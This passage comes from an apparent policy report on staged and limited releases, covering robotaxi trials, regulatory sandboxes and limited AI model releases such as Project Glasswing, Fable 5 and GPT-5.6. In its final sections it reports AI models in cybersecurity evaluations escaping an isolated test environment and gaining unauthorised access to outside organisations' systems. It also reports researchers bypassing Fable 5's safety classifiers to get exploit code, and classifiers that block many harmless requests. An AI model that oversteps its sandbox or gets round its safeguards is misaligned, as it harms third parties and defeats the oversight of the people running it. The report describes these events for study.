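| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have made a large difference, but the true reduction would still probably lie between 85% and 99%.

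Waymo's researchers calculate the expected numbers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They used this approach in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

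The comparison has weaknesses. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. Its benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. That is right for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces the average driver, but a city could also make its roads safer in other ways, such as enforcing drink-driving laws.

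Hawkins notes that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Waymo compiles the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. None of these objections looks large enough to explain a fall of 80%. The more serious gap is that the data cover only crashes, so they leave out incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance without hitting anything.

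The results also carried over well between cities. Across the five areas, Waymo's cars were involved in 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers varied much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. AI tutors gave opposite results in different classrooms, but a driverless car comes with its own driving system, so its results depend less on how local people use it.

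### When a repair fails

Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the street. Waymo said it had installed a software fix in every affected car by mid-November 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has since found that most of the incidents happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is now investigating whether the fix worked.

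In May 2026 Waymo also stopped driving on freeways while it updated its software for construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It later resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, though one car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing the traffic.

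California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused all its US freeway operations, which had covered five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

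The staged permits worked fairly well here. They let the DMV withdraw the part of the release that had gone wrong and leave the rest running, which a single yes-or-no decision would not have allowed. But both cases also show that it is hard to know whether a repair works until someone has watched it on the road. All 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recalls needed the same corrections, because a fault in shared software affects every city at the same time.

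### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a rival service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise told officials. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators, they relied on a video of the crash to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

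The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision, and in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

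The dragging was rare enough that a small trial could easily have missed it, and the repair was straightforward. Cruise lost its permit largely because the regulator could no longer rely on what Cruise said. In the town trial, the company would also hold most of the records, so observers would need their own access to them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send a request to a remote assistant and wait for confirmation that it is safe to go.

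Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual number, so answers took longer and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Its cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes and could not continue without help, though some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the 1,593 cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to fetch it.

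Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gave the city's account. It lists 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

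Waymo's and the city's accounts disagree in places. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but at about 2:20 pm firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking them. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city found at least four. The city warns that its figures are too low because its staff had more urgent work than recording problems with robotaxis. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

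Most of the 42 reports came in between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The release was reversible in that Waymo could stop taking passengers within minutes, but hundreds of cars were still on the streets, and some were stuck. A plan for withdrawing a physical product has to include moving it out of the way of other people.

### Would a smaller fleet have revealed the problem?

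Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The stalls were partly a scale-dependent harm, but the number of assistants matters as much as the number of cars.

Suppose each moving car in a blackout requests help once every 30 minutes and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. Ten assistants can handle 20 requests a minute, but 800 moving cars would send about 27. The queue grows until 200 cars are waiting, because the other 600 send only 20 requests a minute. At 20 answers a minute, each car in the queue then waits about 10 minutes.

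| Cars | Assistants | Cars waiting | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 80 | 1 | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 10 | 200 | 10 minutes |

A trial with 80 cars would have revealed the long waits only if the company had assigned just one assistant to it, but companies tend to staff early trials generously. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote operators it has per car. Outsiders therefore cannot work out when the service became vulnerable.

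Even with one assistant, the small trial would have looked much less alarming. Twenty stationary cars spread over a third of a city would seldom block an ambulance or each other. By contrast, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. A trial of a year or two also might not have included a power cut of this size.

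Smaller fleets had, however, already provided evidence of the problem, though recognizing it required the calculation above. Before the CPUC approved Waymo's paid service in August 2023, city officials had documented dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In June 2025, emergency dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Anyone with those facts, the number of assistants and a plausible rate of requests could have done the calculation. A simulated blackout would have been a better test.

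Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and its staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests to remote assistants. These changes respond to the blackout, but Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can also handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could also cut the wireless links that those assistants depend on. SFMTA asked the CPUC to require emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the size of the fleet. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety issue that needed new rules in that proceeding.

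### Who agreed to the trial?

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, and California has required companies to plan how they will inform passengers and get their consent. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the risk without being asked, and some have objected by interfering with the cars. The New York Times reported at the end of 2018 that people in Chandler, near Phoenix, had attacked Waymo's vans at least 21 times, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

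Because it is impossible to ask every resident, someone has to decide for them, and in California the state does. San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's latest expansion because it feared that stalled cars would block its trams and because cities and counties had no say in whether the service came. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ruled both points out of scope, since they could only check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. The commission had already refused to give cities a veto, which Waymo had opposed on the grounds that it would create a patchwork of local regulations.

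The argument against a patchwork of city rules is strong for a finished product, since a taxi that must stop at every city boundary isn't much use. It is weaker for a trial, because a city that refuses gives researchers a comparison, and a city that can refuse has more power to demand data. SFMTA says that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending.

But the CPUC also received 29 letters supporting the same expansion, including some from organisations of blind people and from Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have had 87 fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 56 fewer cyclist injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Most residents would probably accept that trade if they were offered it.

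American medical regulators have a model for involving communities in trials. Doctors may test some emergency treatments on unconscious patients who cannot consent, but they must first consult representatives of the community and announce the trial, and later publish its results. Robotaxi trials have no real equivalent. Residents can comment publicly on a permit, but the permitting commission's staff must disregard most of what they are likely to raise.

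The burden of these trials also falls unevenly. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development of driverless cars with the time they spend dealing with the vehicles. Patients in delayed ambulances also bear a harm that crash statistics do not include, while the company earns the fares. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a pattern of such interference and demanded a solution from the makers.

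Residents cannot judge the trial without information about it. When the CPUC asked in January 2026 how many cars had stalled, Waymo's representative refused to answer, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company released the totals three weeks later, but the city still could not see where each car had stopped or for how long. New DMV rules from April 2026 give the state more data and new enforcement powers, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

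### How a regulatory sandbox works

California's permits resemble a regulatory sandbox, although the state does not use the name. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed the best-known sandbox in 2015 and opened it in 2016. More than 50 regulators have since copied the idea, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, whose economic model supports limited tests of this kind.

Suppose a firm has written a program that gives people advice on their pensions.

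1. **Entry.** The firm applies. It has to show that the product is new, that it could benefit consumers, that the firm needs the sandbox, and that it is ready to test.
2. **Limits.** The FCA and the firm agree how many customers may take part and for how long, usually up to about six months. The firm may get a restricted licence that covers only the test.
3. **Supervision.** A case officer follows the test. For automated advice, the FCA has asked for a qualified adviser to check what the program recommends.
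4. **Exit.** The firm must have a plan for closing the test at any time without hurting its customers. At the end it reports to the FCA, and then applies for a full licence, changes the product or gives up.

The FCA can also relax one of its own rules for the test, or promise not to punish the firm for problems that arise while it keeps to the agreed plan. The FCA cannot set aside an act of Parliament, and customers keep their right to compensation.

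A sandbox trial has more of the parts of a small-scale staged test than Barnsley's programme does, most importantly a decision at the end. But a sandbox firm recruits customers wherever it can find them. A test would therefore show whether the pension program gives bad advice, but not what happens to a town where everybody follows the same advice.

### Evaluations have mostly counted money

The FCA reviewed the first year of its sandbox in *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). It received 146 applications in two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment. Around a third changed their business model substantially because of what they learned. The FCA had no comparison group, so some of these firms might have done just as well without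 the sandbox. It described the safeguards for customers but did not say how often customers were harmed.

Giulio Cornelli and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024). Firms entered the British sandbox in successive groups, so the researchers could compare those already in it with similar firms that were not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The FCA chose which firms entered, so part of the effect may come from it picking promising ones.

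None of these outcomes measures harm to customers. Investors may have invested more because the FCA had examined the product closely, which would be good for customers, or because the sandbox made regulation cheaper and more predictable, which might or might not be. Cornelli and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. A sandbox that approved every product without checking it could also help firms raise money, at least until customers reported problems.

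Utah's sandbox for legal services shows that harms can be counted. The state's Supreme Court opened it in 2020 to let companies not owned by lawyers, and in some cases software, help people with legal problems. The court's office named three harms in advance: a bad legal result, a failure to use one's rights, and paying for an unnecessary service. Firms had to report complaints regularly, and those offering riskier services had to report more often. This design is better than the FCA's for learning about safety, though many clients never find out that they received bad advice and so will not complain.

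Even careful reporting would miss slow harms. Pension advice, for example, can look fine for six months and turn out to be terrible 20 years later. A sandbox for such a product can find obvious mistakes, but it can't reasonably be expected to do much more.

### Sandbox law in the EU, Britain and the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join in running one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move it to August 2027, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its own sandbox in 2025.

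Articles 57 to 59 of the Act cover the sandboxes. The firm and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. When the test ends, the authority writes a report that the firm can use as evidence of compliance. A firm that follows the plan in good faith does not face fines, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Under certain conditions, Article 59 lets firms reuse personal data for some projects in the public interest.

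Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act allow firms to test certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions outside a sandbox. An authority must approve the test, which may last six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. No robotaxi company in California has had to meet such strict conditions on consent and reversibility. These conditions protect the applicants whom the software screens, but not other applicants who miss out on a job because the software favoured somebody else.

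The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would let firms in areas such as health care, transport and planning test AI products under temporarily modified rules and a licence that officials could withdraw. The government promised not to relax rules that protect consumers, workers, safety or fundamental rights. The Financial Conduct Authority has separately started AI Live Testing, in which banks and insurers try AI on real customers with the regulator's guidance.

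American states have moved faster than the federal government. Utah created an office in 2024 that can sign agreements with AI companies to soften or suspend particular state rules for a year, with one extension. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 allows tests of up to 36 months, during which the attorney general may not prosecute a firm for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The firm must report every quarter on its product's performance, risks and user feedback. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask for two-year exemptions from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. That is a very long time for a test, and a product would usually be in wide use by the end of it.

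### Do sandboxes mainly relax the rules?

Critics think the testing is often an excuse. "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules," said Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, in 2018. In a 2022 article on financial sandboxes, Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska use "riskwashing" for the way a regulator's involvement can make a risky product look safe. Countries also compete to attract firms, which gives each regulator a reason to be lenient.

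Regulators reply that a sandbox gives them more control over a new product. Without one, a small firm might launch badly or stay just outside the rules, and officials would learn about the product only after something went wrong. Regulators also say they relax few rules and add safeguards that the ordinary rules do not require, such as the adviser who checks the pension program.

The reply fits the FCA's scheme reasonably well, though the scheme's results give some reason for doubt. About 90% of the first firms to finish testing moved towards launch, whereas only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. A high pass rate is to be expected, since the FCA had already turned away two-thirds of applicants. Still, a test that nearly every product passes has probably not stopped many bad ones. The criticism applies more strongly to the Cruz bill, whose exemption is its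 main attraction and can outlast any reasonable experiment.

A sandbox can also relax a rule and run a serious test at the same time. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's decision, which the state's rules would normally forbid. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI worked alone. This is a clear condition for moving to the next stage that patients can understand. But even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000, which would be far too many for some medicines.

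## Limited first releases of AI models

AI developers sometimes give a powerful model to a few research groups or firms for some weeks or months before offering it to everybody. These first users differ from a town's residents because the developer selects them. In 2026 the American government began to influence the selection too.

### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

The best-known early limited release was in 2019, when OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

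These stages limited the strength of the technology instead of the number of users. Anybody could download the small version, while OpenAI shared larger ones early with four academic research groups. Irene Solaiman and colleagues describe the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last increase in size made little difference to credibility. OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model.

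Releasing a weak version first is sensible if harm grows smoothly with a model's ability, but it would miss a harm that appears only in the strongest version. OpenAI also had less control over the timetable than it seemed to. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size model, which they made with about $50,000 worth of computing time.

Stability AI, a London company, lost control of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, much faster. On 10 August 2022 it gave researchers the model, including its weights, which are the parameters of the finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Before the company published them for everyone on 22 August, somebody leaked them on the message board 4chan, where users made fake nude pictures of celebrities. The leak shortened the limited stage by only a few days, but it would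 have ended a stage planned to last a year just as early.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced a more restricted release on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They used the model through cloud services, so they had no copy of the weights to leak.

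Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, so it was more of a head start than a test. As a result, people counted the flaws that the model found, and nobody set out to learn how ordinary users would fare with it.

By that measure the project did very well. In its first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

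Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 6,202 reports of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Security experts, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of these reports. About 91% described real flaws, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic applies the 62% to all the reports and estimates that nearly 3,900 describe serious flaws. This estimate is reasonable if the experts checked a representative sample, but too high if they started with the most convincing reports.

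Partners could fix the flaws found in their own software. For open-source software, Anthropic or an outside firm first reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity and looked for an existing fix, then sent a detailed report to the volunteers and staff who maintain the project. Although this process was slow, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports even more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

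Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the backlog has lasted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, though some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

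The trial's most useful result was how far repairs fell behind the discovery of flaws, because few people outside the security industry would have guessed it. It also changed the project. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. It added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic decided to expand after working with its partners and the American government, but did not say what result would have made it keep the group small.

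### The uninvited users

On the first day of the limited release, a small group from a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, partly by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for the contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

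No harm seems to have followed, but that was mostly luck. The group could have sold its access or attacked somebody. A foreign intelligence service that gained access the same way would have been less likely to let journalists hear about it. About 50 organisations had permission to use the model, and each contractor with access made it harder to control who could actually use it.

Anthropic could close the route once it knew about it, because the group had access to the model but not to its weights. This was a large advantage compared with the Stable Diffusion release.

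### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer if a request looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so if a user got past them, the answer would probably still be harmless. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Releasing Fable 5 was consistent with that statement because its classifiers withheld most of those abilities, including many that defenders would have liked to use.

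Before the release, testers from the American and British governments, private firms and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

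The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the withdrawal prevented very little harm. Anthropic has a product to defend, but its claim is fairly specific and other researchers could check it. The government's letter gave no details of its concern.

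Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to users worldwide again the next day.

In its letter of 30 June, the government reserved the right to bring back the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to report security risks and to work with officials on how it releases future models.

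The episode is the clearest case in 2026 of a finding that reversed a release. Amazon, a Glasswing partner, made the finding, so the small community did help expose the problem. But the partners had been using a model without Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic does not describe a stage in which a small group of ordinary customers tried Fable 5 first. After government researchers tested the repaired version, it was also released to the whole public at once.

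The withdrawal shows that a developer can withdraw a model from millions of users within hours if it controls the servers. It also shows why a trial needs a stopping rule, since nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass of the safeguards had to be. Anthropic supported the government's power to block unsafe releases but objected that a narrow bypass should not be enough, because every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way.

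Anthropic has since started to draft such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same. The scale does not specify what score should trigger a withdrawal. A regulator would also want somebody other than the developer to assign the score.

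### GPT-5.6 and the executive order

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies. The sources differ on how much say officials had in which partners were chosen. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who was taking part, whereas Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the partners as government-approved.

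The background was an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model's hacking abilities are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests.
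2. If they are, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will have it early.

The order rules out requiring a licence or approval to release a model. OpenAI's preview began 24 days after the order, so officials and the company were improvising a process that was not required until August.

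It is doubtful that OpenAI's limited preview was fully voluntary. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to take a rival's product off the market without needing a licensing law, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a polite request as more than a request. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders, but described the preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

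OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest customers could still get their work done. A limited release suits the second question well, because real security teams will make harmless requests that are missing from the lists a laboratory uses to measure how often a classifier blocks them wrongly. To test whether the safeguards stopped misuse, OpenAI relied more on its own attacks. Before the preview, it had used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single graphics processor to search automatically for general ways round the safeguards.

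Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) nevertheless calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a federal review.

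OpenAI released all three versions of the model on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports. The limited release had lasted 13 days. Axios mentions extra testing and meetings but no finding that changed the model or delayed its release. The testers may have found nothing serious. But if officials never gave permission, as the White House insists, it is unclear who could have refused permission.

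Anthropic has since made part of its staged release permanent. In October it opened three levels of access for security professionals, who have fewer requests blocked if they qualify, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. All three levels include Mythos 5.1 and will include later models. Access now extends well beyond the original 50 organisations, but unlike a stage in a release, a level does not require Anthropic to eventually decide whether everyone else should have the same access.

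### Who decided, and on what evidence

| Release | First users | What people measured | Who widened it | Did a finding change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone, with a weaker version; four research groups had larger ones | Misuse and how convincing the text was | OpenAI | No sign of it |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Software flaws found and repaired | Anthropic, in contact with the government | It changed who joined and what help they got |
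| Fable 5 | The public, after expert testing | Ways round the safeguards | Anthropic, then the government after the withdrawal | Yes, but only after wide release |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Misuse and wrongly blocked requests | OpenAI, after government testing | None reported |

None of the developers in these cases published in advance a result that would stop them from widening the release. GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 might have been released widely on the same dates whatever the early users found, so reaching general release without trouble is only weak evidence of safety. The early stages can still be useful, because a developer can notice a disaster without having defined one beforehand.

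The developer also had most of the information in each release. Government testers had independent access to GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, which is an improvement on 2019, but the executive order is about hacking abilities. It does not assign anyone to study how a model affects schools or people who never use it.

### What partner firms cannot reveal

Suppose 20 companies each let 500 employees use a new model, and none of the 10,000 comes to harm. By the rule of three, the harm rate among people like them is below about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose the model gives dangerous advice about dieting to one teenager in 1,000. The companies employ no teenagers, so the preview could not have revealed this, even with twice as many companies. If ten million teenagers later use the model, it will give dangerous advice to 10,000 of them.

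Partner firms' staff also differ from the public in that they use the model for work, with colleagues who can spot a bad answer and lawyers who have reviewed the contract. They seldom turn to it out of loneliness. A preview among security teams would probably have missed the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It would also reveal little about externalities or harms that depend on the scale of use.

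For finding software flaws, however, the Glasswing partners were close to an ideal sample. They own or maintain the programs attackers would target, and they can judge whether a reported flaw is real. A company should choose a small community based on the harm people are worried about, and a general-purpose model needs more than one community. For example, the company could run a preview with security firms alongside one with a few schools and clinics.

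### Does early access favour the powerful?

Access to Mythos Preview gave the partners an advantage over their competitors. At one partner bank, it helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account. A small bank outside the project did not have that help. Foreign organisations were also at a disadvantage in June, when an American order could cut them off overnight and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

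Anthropic's best answer is that these organisations maintain software that many others depend on. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects that could not have paid, and gave $4 million to groups that support them. Later stages of the release included hospitals and water companies, and the executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

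This is a good reason to start with the makers of shared software, but a weaker one to start with a particular bank, whose fraud checks protect only its own customers. Users who update slowly may even be worse off for a while, because attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. A rural hospital with old computers and no security staff could stay exposed for months after a large company has repaired its systems.

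### How much time a limited stage gains

A developer can hold back its own model, but other developers will soon build something similar, and some of them publish the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months.

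If the lag of six to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would be expected in October or November 2026. On that timeline, the head start was long enough for partners to repair thousands of flaws in their own products, but too short for open-source maintainers, judging by the 4% in the ledger. Faster repairs would have helped the maintainers more than a longer delay.

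The lag does not justify a very short preview. OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days and could have lasted almost seven times as long within even a three-month lag. Pressure from rival companies with closed models, and from customers who want the new product, probably matters more. But the lag is too short for holding a model back until slow harms appear. If a developer waited three years to see whether people lose their skills, people would have switched to another developer's model long before then.

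Open-weight releases also lack the last safeguard of a staged test, which is the developer's ability to withdraw the model. When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off the same day. If the public had been able to download the weights, the order would have had almost no effect, because thousands of copies would have been running on other people's computers.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can first test the model in stages by hosting it on its own servers and gradually giving more people access. This would catch some ordinary faults, but the developer would learn less about misuse, because people who have the weights can remove safeguards that users of the hosted version cannot. The testers should therefore also try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

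### When the test gets out

A test stays small only if someone contains it. In the summer of 2026, two companies found that laboratory evaluations can endanger people when the AI agents being tested have strong hacking skills. Such evaluations are normally safe because the tasks are imaginary.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs. The models were told to break into imaginary companies and that they had no internet connection. They were in fact connected because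 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

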